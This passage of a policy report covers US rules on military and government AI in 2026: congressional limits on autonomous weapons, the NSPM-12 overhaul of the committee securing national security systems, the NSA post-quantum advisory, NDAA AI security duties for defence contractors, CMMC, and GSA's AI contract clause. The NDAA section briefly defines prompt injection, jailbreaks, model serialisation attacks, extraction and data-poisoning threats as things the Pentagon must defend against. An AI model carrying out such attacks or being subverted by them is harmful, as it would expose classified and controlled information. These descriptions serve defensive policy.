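The bill would prevent the Pentagon from abolishing the reviews by rewriting its own directive. It would not ban autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its nuclear rule is narrower than the one in NSM-25's framework, which also covered actions critical to informing the president's decision.

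The bill does not specify how much human judgement is enough. The required features would help an operator intervene, but an operator supervising 50 drones might not have time to use them. The requirement may also have exceptions. A similar Senate bill, S. 4682, requires the features only "to the maximum extent practicable", and in some cases only when appropriate to the weapon's design.

Enforcement would depend heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

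Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. NOTUS describes this provision more narrowly, as protecting "constitutionally protected groups or individuals". The Arms Control Association considers the draft's safeguards less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

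Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 but needs authorisation from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The Senate committee's bill stalled on 14 July, when a vote to open debate failed despite a 50 to 46 majority (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee released a final version of the legislation on 8 December (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). That version includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous defences against small drones (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The Senate committee's broader rules on autonomous weapons will become law only if Congress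 includes them in the version it enacts.

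## Cybersecurity rules for national security systems (NSPM-12)

Much of the AI that military and intelligence staff use, other than AI in weapons, runs on classified networks and other national security systems. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) issues binding security rules for these systems. On 12 June 2026, a week after signing NSPM-11, Trump rebuilt the committee through NSPM-12, a memorandum on cybersecurity.

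The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) mentions AI only when it cites NSPM-11 by title, but its security rules apply to any national security system that runs an AI model. NSPM-11 had also directed the committee and OMB to write the policy on AI use in those systems together.

### The rebuilt committee

The committee has four members, each acting through a senior official:

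- the Secretary of War, through the Pentagon's chief information officer;
- the Director of National Intelligence, through the intelligence community's chief information officer;
- the director of OMB, through the Federal Chief Information Officer;
- the director of the NSA, as National Manager, through the Deputy National Manager.

A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. Eight other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, can recommend advisers to the members.

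Four members can probably agree on a rule faster than a large committee could. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so two of the four belong to the same department. Civilian departments that own classified systems, such as State and the Treasury, have no seat and depend on OMB to represent them. The memorandum does not specify how the committee decides when its members disagree. It gave the committee 30 days to revise its operating procedures, and the revised procedures may settle the question.

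### Binding directives and emergency directives

The committee can issue directives and standards for all national security systems, and the agencies that own or operate those systems must comply. It can also order an individual agency to take "any lawful action" in operating a system to protect it from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. The memorandum bases these powers on a statute that lets the president delegate functions to officials, so the committee's members exercise the president's authority.

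The National Manager can issue emergency directives without the committee, but only if there is a "substantial" threat to the security of these systems or intelligence that an adversary has both the ability and the intent to target them. A directive goes to the head of an agency, through an official such as its chief information officer, and can cover systems that another organisation uses or operates on the agency's behalf.

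If the NSA learned that foreign hackers could extract secrets from a classified model through a flaw in the software that runs it, the National Manager could order the model taken offline the same day. Such an order would not conflict with NSPM-11's rule against outside control of deployed AI, because that rule concerns control by companies and adversaries, not by the government.

A clause at the end of NSPM-12 could weaken both kinds of directive. It bars implementation measures that "impede the conduct or support of" Pentagon or intelligence activities. Read literally, it would let a military unit resist any order to disconnect a system it was using. A narrower reading, in which the clause protects operations only from serious interference, fits better with the rest of the memorandum. Emergency directives would be of little use if they could never disrupt anyone's work.

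### Standards, inventories, incidents and cloud services

NSPM-12 makes NIST's cybersecurity standards the minimum for national security systems, unless the committee provides otherwise. If NIST issued a security standard for AI systems, the standard would therefore apply to classified ones without a separate decision by the committee, though the committee could adapt it.

Every agency must keep an inventory of its national security systems, update it annually and make it available to the National Manager. It must at least give the agency's total number of information systems and how many of them are national security systems. The inventory does not have to list AI uses, so a classified network with a dozen models could appear as a single system.

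Agencies may find it difficult even to count their systems. In GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems* (2026), Hemant Baidwan, a former vice chair of the council of federal information security chiefs now at the company Knox, says that many agencies still have incomplete inventories and rely on manual reporting. Trump also ordered a working group to resolve disagreements over which civilian agency systems count as national security systems. Its decisions help determine whether M-25-21 applies to AI in those systems.

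The National Manager had to recommend thresholds for reporting security incidents, the committee had to update its policies, and agencies then had to change their own. With 60 days for each step, the process could run until about 9 December 2026. The thresholds will determine whether an agency has to report an AI malfunction. A wrong answer from a model may not count as a security incident, although a leak of classified text to the wrong user clearly would.

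The committee also had to ask cloud companies accredited to host national security systems for recommended security settings, known as baselines. It then decides independently whether to recommend those baselines to the National Manager. The request excludes providers that support compartmented intelligence missions, which have especially strict access rules. The CIA can negotiate separate treatment for the commercial cloud services it provides to other agencies.

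| Task | Who | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the committee's operating procedures | CNSS | 12 July 2026 |
| Issue a roadmap and priorities for the next calendar year | CNSS | 11 August 2026 |
| Recommend incident reporting standards | National Manager | 11 August 2026 |
| Decide which of the National Manager's standing directives to keep | CNSS | 10 September 2026 |
| Review all existing committee policies | CNSS | 10 September 2026 |
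| Report on classified cloud services for civilian agencies | CNSS | 10 September 2026 |
| Request security baselines from cloud companies | CNSS | 10 October 2026 |

The cloud report has to fit with the computing roadmap that NSPM-11 ordered, since a civilian agency without a suitable classified cloud may have nowhere to run a large model. Under the memorandum, the committee must share its guidance through a portal for system owners and operators, so outsiders may not be able to tell which deadlines it met.

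### What changed from NSD-42 and NSM-8

NSPM-12 rescinded two earlier directives. President George H. W. Bush's National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42) of 1990 created the committee under an earlier name and made the NSA director the National Manager. A Pentagon official chaired the committee, and about 20 departments and agencies had votes. Biden's National Security Memorandum 8 (NSM-8) of 2022 strengthened the National Manager's authority, allowing the director to issue both emergency directives and standing "binding operational directives".

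Trump moved the power to issue standing directives from the National Manager to the committee, but the National Manager kept the power to issue emergency directives. The committee had to decide which of the National Manager's existing directives were still necessary and, where appropriate, write them into its own. The National Manager would then rescind the originals.

HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026) is only partly right to describe the memorandum as an expansion of NSA authority. The NSA has a large role in the new system, approving cryptography, staffing the committee's secretariat and helping OMB check civilian agencies. But NSD-42 had already given it many of its technical duties, such as certifying equipment and testing systems for weaknesses. Outside cryptography, a standing directive now has to go through a committee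 on which the NSA has one of four seats.

The memorandum gave the White House more new authority than it gave the NSA. A member of the National Security Council staff now chairs the committee in place of a Pentagon official, and OMB oversees civilian agencies' compliance. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026), the memorandum aims to defend civilian agencies' national security systems as well as military and intelligence ones. OMB's influence over budgets could help achieve this, although the memorandum provides no new money.

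### The policy on AI in national security systems

Section 3(c) of NSPM-11 gave the committee and OMB until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy governing AI use in national security systems. They had to coordinate with the president's science adviser and consult the heads of relevant intelligence agencies. The policy must include implementation and reporting requirements and follow NSPM-11's four pillars. It should also "maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate".

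No public copy or announcement of the policy was known as of early December, three months after the deadline. Officials may have issued it privately, because section 3(c) does not require publication. They may instead have been late, since the committee's operating procedures were due only 53 days before the AI policy and it had to review all its cybersecurity rules at about the same time.

If the drafters followed M-25-21 closely, its safeguards for high-impact AI, such as testing and human oversight, would fill much of the gap left by the 2024 framework. Other parts of M-25-21 would work badly in classified systems. Its definition of high-impact AI includes effects on classified information, so an agency could find that many routine tools were high-impact, including software for marking documents "Secret" or "Top Secret". The right to appeal would be of little use to a traveller who could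 not find out that a classified tool had flagged them. Agencies could not publish full inventories or detailed explanations of their waivers without revealing secrets, so the drafters would need a substitute, such as reports to inspectors general or congressional committees.

Copying M-25-21's exemption for intelligence agencies into the policy for consistency could cause a bigger problem, because the policy would then leave out some of the main users of AI in national security systems.

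Whether the policy binds agencies may depend on its form. NSPM-12 requires agencies to obey the committee's "directives and complementary standards", while section 3(c) of NSPM-11 calls for a "policy". The committee could avoid any dispute over whether agencies must comply by issuing the main requirements as a directive.

### From the committee to a hosting company

Suppose the Commerce Department uses a language model to search classified reports for export control violations, and a cloud company runs the model for it. The committee then issues a directive requiring operators of AI systems to record each time an administrator opens the files containing the model's weights, and to keep the records for a year.

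1. The directive binds the Commerce Department, whose chief information officer has to identify the systems it covers. If the department left the model's system out of its inventory, it may miss the requirement.
2. The contracting officer checks the company's contract. If it already requires compliance with current and future CNSS directives, the company has to start keeping the records, though it may ask for more money. If not, the department has to negotiate a change.
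3. The cloud company passes the requirement to any subcontractor whose staff can open the files. A developer that delivered the model and has no further access would have nothing to record.
4. OMB checks whether the department has complied and can ask the NSA to assess the system.

National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) says the framework applies to contractors that operate national security systems for an agency. The framework does cover those systems, but a contractor's duty to comply comes from its contract. A company that refused the new contract term would not violate NSPM-12, but the department could not keep using the system in breach of the directive.

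An emergency directive would follow the same route much faster. If the National Manager ordered the department to disconnect the model, the department would have to tell the company to do it. A sensible hosting contract would name someone who can act on such an order at any hour and specify who pays for the lost service.

### The post-quantum advisory

On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum and ordinary computers. It cited recent discoveries by frontier AI companies that affect the security of some cryptography in use, but did not name the affected systems.

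The announcement was not an emergency directive. It "advises" its readers, cites no power under NSPM-12, and addresses vendors directly, whereas an emergency directive goes to an agency head. It fits better with the National Manager's ordinary duty to circulate information about threats. An agency would not disobey an order merely by doing nothing in response.

The binding requirements come from the committee's Policy 15, which NSPM-12 makes the standard for commercial cryptography in these systems. The NSA (2026) explained in October that all new commercial national security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and that by 2030 agencies must phase out older systems that cannot. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the first requirement more strictly, as a duty to use the algorithms in new purchases from 1 January.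 A system could meet the NSA's version with the new algorithms installed but switched off.

A separate order, EO 14412 (Federal Register, 2026), requires the National Manager to report to the president, through the committee, on agencies' progress in moving their national security systems to the new cryptography. The first report is due by 19 December 2026, with further reports every year until the move is complete.

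The advisory could affect agencies buying computers for classified AI. The NSA warns that the cryptography that checks a device's built-in software may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. An agency that bought AI servers without quantum-resistant checks might have to replace them early. The NSA also wants systems to have enough memory and processing power to change algorithms again. There is good reason for this, as Otto reports that Anthropic had just published research that weakened the mathematical case for two of the main post-quantum standards, though it found no practical way to break them.

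Agencies cannot finish the work immediately. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that operators can change some settings at once, but most of the advisory's six steps require replacing infrastructure in phases. For example, operators cannot issue new digital certificates until they have set up the authorities that sign them. Supply is also limited, as only 16 post-quantum products had the necessary federal certification in September.

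## AI security duties for defense contractors

NSPM-12 affects contractors only when they run national security systems for an agency. Most defence contractors instead keep military information on their own business networks, under purchasing rules that predate today's AI tools. Congress ordered AI-specific rules in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 covers the Pentagon's AI security generally, and section 1513 covers the companies that supply its AI. No rule had been published under either section by early December 2026, so contractors' duties still come mainly from older clauses on protecting information.

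### The Pentagon's own policy

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement one AI security policy for the whole department. The policy has to address threats that ordinary network security may miss:

- model serialisation attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in a saved model file so that it runs when a computer loads the file;
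- prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains hidden instructions that the model follows;
- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards;
- model extraction, or copying a model by studying its answers;
- tampering, data leaks and attacks through suppliers.

The Secretary also had to review the Pentagon's existing practices and report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to cover unauthorised AI software as well as approved systems, including models from companies based in "foreign countries of concern". Unauthorised use matters because an employee can leak a document by pasting it into a public chatbot even if every approved system is secure.

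Section 1512 places no duties on suppliers. Summaries sometimes attribute parts of section 1513 to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), for example, lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512, but those terms appear in section 1513.

### The framework for suppliers

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the Pentagon acquires. The Secretary must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make suppliers follow it. The framework has to cover:

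- insider threats, and training in AI-specific risks;
- supply chains, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to change what a model learns;
- tampering by adversaries;
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems or data;
- routine security management, including continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

A "covered entity" is one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. "Other agreement" includes deals outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Covered AI means a system the Pentagon has acquired, along with its source code, model weights, training data, methods and evaluation software.

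A shipbuilder that uses a chatbot to draft its invoices is therefore outside section 1513, because the Pentagon has not acquired the chatbot. A developer that sells its model only to another contractor also appears to be outside the definition, since it has no agreement with the Pentagon. The DFARS amendment could still reach that developer through flow-down. In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects the requirements to extend deep into the supply chain, regardless of company size.

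Security has to be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. The strictest requirements, which apply to the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems. This could be expensive for a developer that keeps its model weights in an ordinary commercial data centre. As far as practicable, requirements also have to fit the supplier's task, so a company that only stores a model should not have to meet rules written for training one.

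Before imposing requirements, the Secretary must consider their costs and benefits to the Pentagon, national security and American technological leadership. In particular, the Secretary must weigh slower AI development and deployment against reduced security risks. The test sets no threshold, so it would not by itself rule out an expensive requirement or a weak one. It also does not list costs to suppliers as a separate factor, so a small company's expenses count only if they affect the Pentagon or the country, for instance by driving the company out of the market.

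Congress wanted the framework to extend existing Pentagon programmes where feasible, and named the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect information. CMMC would need substantial additions for this purpose, because a company can keep every document confidential and still deliver a model that someone has sabotaged through its training data.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the DFARS amendment. The framework must include its own timetable, but there will be no timetable until the framework is written. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC began with a provision in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020 and took effect only recently. At the same pace, AI requirements would reach contracts in late 2031.

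### What happened at the reporting dates

Section 1513 set only one date, 16 June 2026, when the Secretary's status update to the congressional defence committees was due. The section 1512 policy was due the same day. By early December there was no public sign of the policy, the update or the August report. In August, three weeks before the report's deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as still to come. The Pentagon may have delivered all three privately, since the statute does not require it to publish them.

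There was also no public sign of a proposed DFARS rule, which is better evidence of delay because the Pentagon would normally publish such a rule for comment. It could act faster through a class deviation, an instruction that changes contract clauses across the department before the regulation changes. The Pentagon used one in February 2026 to reorganise its cybersecurity clauses.

*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September. The instruction requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified, have a person approve AI changes to security-critical functions, and record which models they used. It also bars entering non-public defence code and documentation into generative AI services unless those services are on the department's systems or approved for its staff. Because the instruction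 covers only software development, it would not meet section 1512's requirement for a policy on all AI systems.

### Chinese AI and model assessments

Section 1532 of the same act bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring certain foreign AI. According to Freshfields, the ban covers AI from:

- DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and entities that High Flyer owns, funds or supports;
- companies based in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or subject to unmitigated control or influence from those countries;
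- companies on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

The Secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterterrorism. Freshfields reads the act as also restricting what contractors use on defense contracts, and expects them to have to certify compliance. It is unclear how the ban applies to an American product built by retraining a Chinese open-weight model. Contractors would be wise to ask their suppliers which model a product is based on, because its name may not reveal this.

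Section 1533 creates a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to write common guidelines for assessing AI models. The guidelines must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. Suppliers could benefit if one assessment satisfied several military buyers, but the guidelines could also duplicate the testing methods that NSPM-11 ordered the NSA to produce.

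### What contractors already have to do

Most current duties depend on the information a contractor holds. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government policy requires people to protect, such as many technical drawings. DFARS clause 252.204-7012 requires a contractor that handles CUI for the Pentagon to follow the 110 security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171, Revision 2, and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them.

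CMMC is a way of checking compliance and has three levels.

| Level | Information | Who assesses | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public contract information | The company, against 15 basic requirements | In force |
| 2 | CUI | The company or a private assessor, against the 110 requirements | The Pentagon may require only self-assessment |
| 3 | The most sensitive CUI | Government assessors | Suspended |

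The programme's first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have made private assessment a standard requirement for many Level 2 contracts from 10 November 2026, but the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced its suspension on 13 July. Phase 1 and the DFARS clause remained in force. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October a Pentagon task force had outlined several short- and medium-term reforms. No replacement for Phase 2 had been made public by early December.

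McDermott's *FAR Council speeds up CUI Rules while DoW slows down* (2026) explains that, despite the suspension, a contract clause requiring outside certification still applies until a contracting officer removes it. Main contractors can also keep their own requirements for suppliers. L3Harris's missile business had told suppliers handling CUI to prove they were certified by 30 July 2026 where the Pentagon contract required it, and the suspension did not require companies to withdraw such notices.

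The cloud rules can apply to AI services. If a contractor uses an external cloud provider to store, process or transmit CUI, the DFARS clause requires the provider to meet security requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. Running a document that contains CUI through a model on a developer's servers counts as processing it, even if the developer deletes the text seconds later.

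ISOO (2026), the National Archives office that oversees classified information and controlled unclassified information (CUI), issued a separate notice to federal agencies, not contractors, on 30 March 2026. It prohibits agency personnel from entering either kind of information into AI systems that lack suitable protection. The notice also bars the use of any "Internet-enabled" system, which, read literally, could exclude cloud services that meet the government's own standards for CUI. The more sensible reading is that staff may use a system accredited for classified information or one that meets the CUI standards, depending on the information involved.

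A FAR rule proposed in June 2026 would extend CUI protections to nearly all federal contractors. It uses Revision 3 of the NIST standard, while the DFARS clause still uses Revision 2, so a company with both civilian and military customers might have to meet both versions. Officials intend to finish the rule by the end of 2026, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by Secureframe, which sells compliance software.

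### An example: a tool that reads repair manuals

Suppose a company with 200 employees sells the Army a tool that answers mechanics' questions about vehicle repairs. For each question, the tool finds the relevant pages in the repair manuals, which are CUI, and sends them to a model that another company runs on its own servers. The Army's contract contains the DFARS clause and requires a Level 2 self-assessment.

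The table separates the company's present duties from those that section 1513 could add. The future duties are projections from the statute, because the Pentagon has not published the framework.

| Subject | Duty today | Possible duty under section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Company network | Meet the 110 requirements, report the self-assessment result and affirm compliance every year | Guard against insiders who could alter or steal the tool |
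| Outside model | Use a provider that meets the FedRAMP Moderate requirements | Check for tampering and poisoned training data |
| Incidents | Report cyber incidents within 72 hours | Also report AI-specific incidents, such as a successful prompt injection |
| Source code and test data | Protect them if they contain CUI or the contract requires it | Protect them as components of AI that the Pentagon acquired |

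If the company falls slightly short, it may be able to obtain conditional Level 2 status. This status lasts up to 180 days and requires an approved plan to fix the gaps, according to Fenwick's *A Contractor’s Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*. The plan would not excuse using an unsuitable cloud provider in the meantime, because the cloud rule is a separate contract duty.

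Before a defense contractor can safely send documents to a model supplier, the supplier must agree to meet the cloud security standard, report incidents, preserve evidence after an attack and give the government access for forensic work. The contractor may also have to hold the supplier to OMB's limits on training with agency data and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term.

A 200-person company may not be able to persuade a large developer to accept all this. It could instead buy access to the model through a government cloud service that already has the necessary approval. It could also run an open-weight model on its own servers, which would keep the manuals in-house. But hosting the model would make the company directly responsible for meeting more of section 1513's future requirements. It would also have to avoid Chinese models covered by section 1532, which rules out many of the strongest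 open ones.

The Archives notice binds the Army's staff but not the company. If the tool sent manual pages to an unsuitable system, the notice would prohibit mechanics from using it with CUI, and the Army could not use the tool for its main purpose.

Section 1513 would cover the tool because the Army acquired it. If the company used the same tool only to help its own engineers read the manuals, section 1513 would probably not apply. The cloud rule would apply, because the pages would still go to an outside provider.

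### Enforcement through the False Claims Act

The Pentagon has its usual contract remedies, and the Justice Department can also sue under the False Claims Act if a company knowingly submits a false claim for payment or makes a false statement that is material to one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not honest mistakes. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person, often an employee, can also sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the money recovered.

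LOGZONE, a contractor in Huntsville, Alabama, agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had knowingly submitted false claims on two Navy contracts while failing to implement required NIST controls between May 2021 and March 2025, according to Secureframe. Government assessors had scored its security at minus 170 on a scale from minus 203 to 110. The allegations concerned ordinary cybersecurity, not AI, and the settlement is not a court finding of liability.

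The same law could apply to the company with the manual-reading tool. Suppose an engineer warns in March that the model supplier does not meet the cloud standard, and an executive who has read the warning affirms full compliance in June. The warning would be strong evidence that the executive knew the statement was false. The case would be weaker if the supplier had secretly moved the model to a different data centre, but a company that never checked its supplier's arrangements might still be reckless.

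McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) advises contractors that the CMMC suspension leaves this risk in place. The suspension may even make a false statement more damaging, because the Pentagon now relies more on companies' self-assessments. AI requirements under section 1513 would add to the statements that companies could get wrong.

### The burden on small firms

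The Pentagon justified the suspension by arguing that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work. The Small Business Administration estimates that outside certification costs about $593,800 per small firm, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). A large contractor can spread that cost over many contracts, but for a small company it could exceed the profit from its first contract.

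There were also too few assessors. Poireault (2026), in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*, reports that about 80,000 companies were expected to need Phase 2 assessments. Roughly 100 organisations were approved to carry them out, and certificates last three years, so each organisation would have had to complete about 267 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. GAO found in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not assessed and documented how it would deal with a shortage of assessors.

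The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, replies that small firms have passed outside assessments and that about 2,000 contractors are now certified. It describes the programme as market-based and "the converse of bureaucracy". The Cyber AB has an interest in continued certification, and 2,000 is only 2.5 per cent of the companies expected to need it. The firms that have already passed are also probably those that could most easily pay. Still, their success shows that small companies can meet the standard.

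A better argument for outside checks is that the Pentagon has to know whether its information is safe. Thieves can steal a missile drawing from a small supplier or a large one, and a supplier may not realise how weak its defences are. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, quotes the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as acknowledging that the department still has to work out how to prove contractors' compliance. She also objected that CMMC checks security at a single point in time. Section 1513's requirement for continuous monitoring would address that complaint, though a small company might have to pay for new software or staff.

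Ending outside assessment would probably solve only part of the cost problem. The Small Business Administration estimates that a self-assessment costs about $388,600, roughly two-thirds of the cost of certification, according to Secureframe. Clearer marking of CUI could save money without weakening protection. Several industry groups told the task force that officials and main contractors label information inconsistently and so impose the full requirements on suppliers that never handle CUI. In the manual-reading example, accurate labels would let the company send unrestricted pages to an ordinary model and use the expensive service only for controlled ones.

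### Contractor security in the 2027 defence bill

The House version of the 2027 defense bill, passed on 22 July 2026, would require the Pentagon to brief Congress on how CMMC affects small businesses. Section 1626 of the stalled Senate bill would create grants of up to $100,000 each, and up to $50 million in total, to help small businesses and new entrants pay for Level 2 assessments. If every recipient got the maximum, the money would help 500 companies and cover about a sixth of the estimated cost for each.

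In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Bynum, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a new DFARS restriction on contracts tied to an AI "functional bill of materials". Such a document could help a buyer discover, for example, that an American product contains a Chinese model. Like the bill's provisions on autonomous weapons, the proposal was not yet law in early December.

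## The General Services Administration's AI contract clause

The Pentagon had published no AI security rules for its suppliers by early December 2026, but the General Services Administration (GSA) had had an AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in effect since 19 October. GSA published two drafts and rewrote much of the text before the clause took effect. In *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns*, Ramish and Colson (2026) call the first draft the earliest acquisition regulation clause to deal specifically with AI systems.

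### The government's central buyer

GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies use. Its best-known programme, the Multiple Award Schedule, works like a catalogue. GSA agrees terms and prices with a company, and any agency can order the company's product under that contract. GSA also runs government-wide contracts for technology and professional services, and negotiates discounts under a programme called OneGov. Under one OneGov deal, a Maryland firm offers agencies cheaper licences and pilots until 30 September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

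Congress has authorised GSA to issue the GSAR to control its relationship with contractors (GSA, 2021). A change to GSA's standard terms can therefore affect orders from agencies that had no part in writing it. The first draft of the AI clause defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through GSA, with no exception for the Pentagon, so it could have applied to a military order for office software.

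GSA updates Schedule contracts through a "refresh", in which it sends every contractor the same modification. Contractors have 60 days to accept it, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). Acceptance is formally voluntary, but the law firm Bradley (2026) warns that companies that do not accept risk losing their contracts.

### The March draft

GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026 with the advance notice for the Schedule's 31st refresh. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term it did not define. It required a contractor to:

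- disclose every AI system used in the work within 30 days of award;
- use only American AI, with no components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled;
- accept that the government owned its prompts, the system's answers and any custom development, and not use government data to train models;
- report confirmed or suspected security incidents within 72 hours, with daily updates until they were resolved;
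- answer for every "service provider", meaning any outside company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI;
- let the clause override conflicting commercial terms, including the service provider's;
- license the system to the government for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted.

OMB's M-25-22 had asked agencies to maximise their use of American AI, but GSA's clause banned foreign AI outright. Read literally, the ban would have excluded most commercial models, because their developers rely on open-source software with contributors around the world.

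The licence also barred the system from refusing a request because of the company's "discretionary policies", although GSA could not require the company to retrain the model. A vendor would have had to remove a filter that blocked lawful requests, but could have left in place refusals that came from the model's training. An official using the system might not be able to tell whether a filter or the training had caused a refusal.

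Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft came a week after the government's public break with Anthropic. GSA had probably started writing it before the break, because the clause carries a February date and, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA dates the first draft to January.

The terms on outside suppliers had a more basic problem, because a contract cannot bind a company that has not signed it. If a developer's subscription terms let it keep prompts for a month and the clause forbade this, the clause would prevail between GSA and the seller, but the developer could still keep the prompts. The seller would then be in breach unless it persuaded the developer to change its terms or found another model.

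### A contract revision instead of rulemaking

GSA initially allowed 14 days for comments. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out that the agency used the refresh process instead of the traditional notice-and-comment procedure for regulations. GSA later extended the deadline to 3 April and moved the clause to the next refresh, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

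The official basis for the clause was OMB policy. Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* describes GSA as acting under M-25-22. A GSA (2026) memorandum on overhauling its regulation also allows a class deviation to add language that an executive order or OMB memorandum requires. GSA had reason to hurry because M-26-04 gave agencies until 11 March to update their purchasing policies.

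That explanation works for the ban on training with government data, which OMB had told agencies to include in their contracts, but not for the ban on foreign components or the "any lawful Government purpose" licence, which OMB had not required. Those two terms were new policy choices with large effects on suppliers, so they most needed a longer comment period.

### The June draft

GSA published a second draft in the Federal Register on 17 June, accepted comments for 47 days, and held a public listening session on 14 July. GSA said in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) that the subject was complex and that it wanted feedback before choosing a "deviation and/or formal rulemaking".

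Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compare the drafts in detail in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | When a large language model will process government data |
| Exclusions | None | Models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and models incidental to the purchase |
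| Contracts covered | Schedule contracts | All contracts that GSA administers |
| Disclosure of AI used | Within 30 days of award | Within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract sets another date |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited, including components | Contractors must maximise use of models under US jurisdiction and control; low-risk foreign components allowed |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose; no refusals based on company policy | Only the purposes in the contract or order; the ban on refusals removed |
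| Outside suppliers | Contractor responsible for all of them | Four defined roles, each with its own flow-down clause; contractor must exercise due diligence |
| Ideological neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Contractor must "ensure" compliance |
| Cost of removing a model after termination for bias | Contractor pays reasonable costs | The same, up to a cap set by the contracting officer |
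| Changes for a single order | The parties can agree to revise many terms | Contracting officer must authorise them in writing |

Government ownership of data, the training ban, the 72-hour incident deadline and the override of commercial terms all remained.

The new trigger did not always narrow the clause. If a consultancy used a chatbot to draft a report for an agency and government data passed through the chatbot, the clause could apply even though the agency was not buying AI. The exclusion for incidental use might have exempted such a contract, but GSA did not define "incidental".

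The draft added protections for contractors, who kept ownership of their "background data", such as reference libraries that a model consults. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also lists a trade secret exception to the documentation duties, and a right to written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause.

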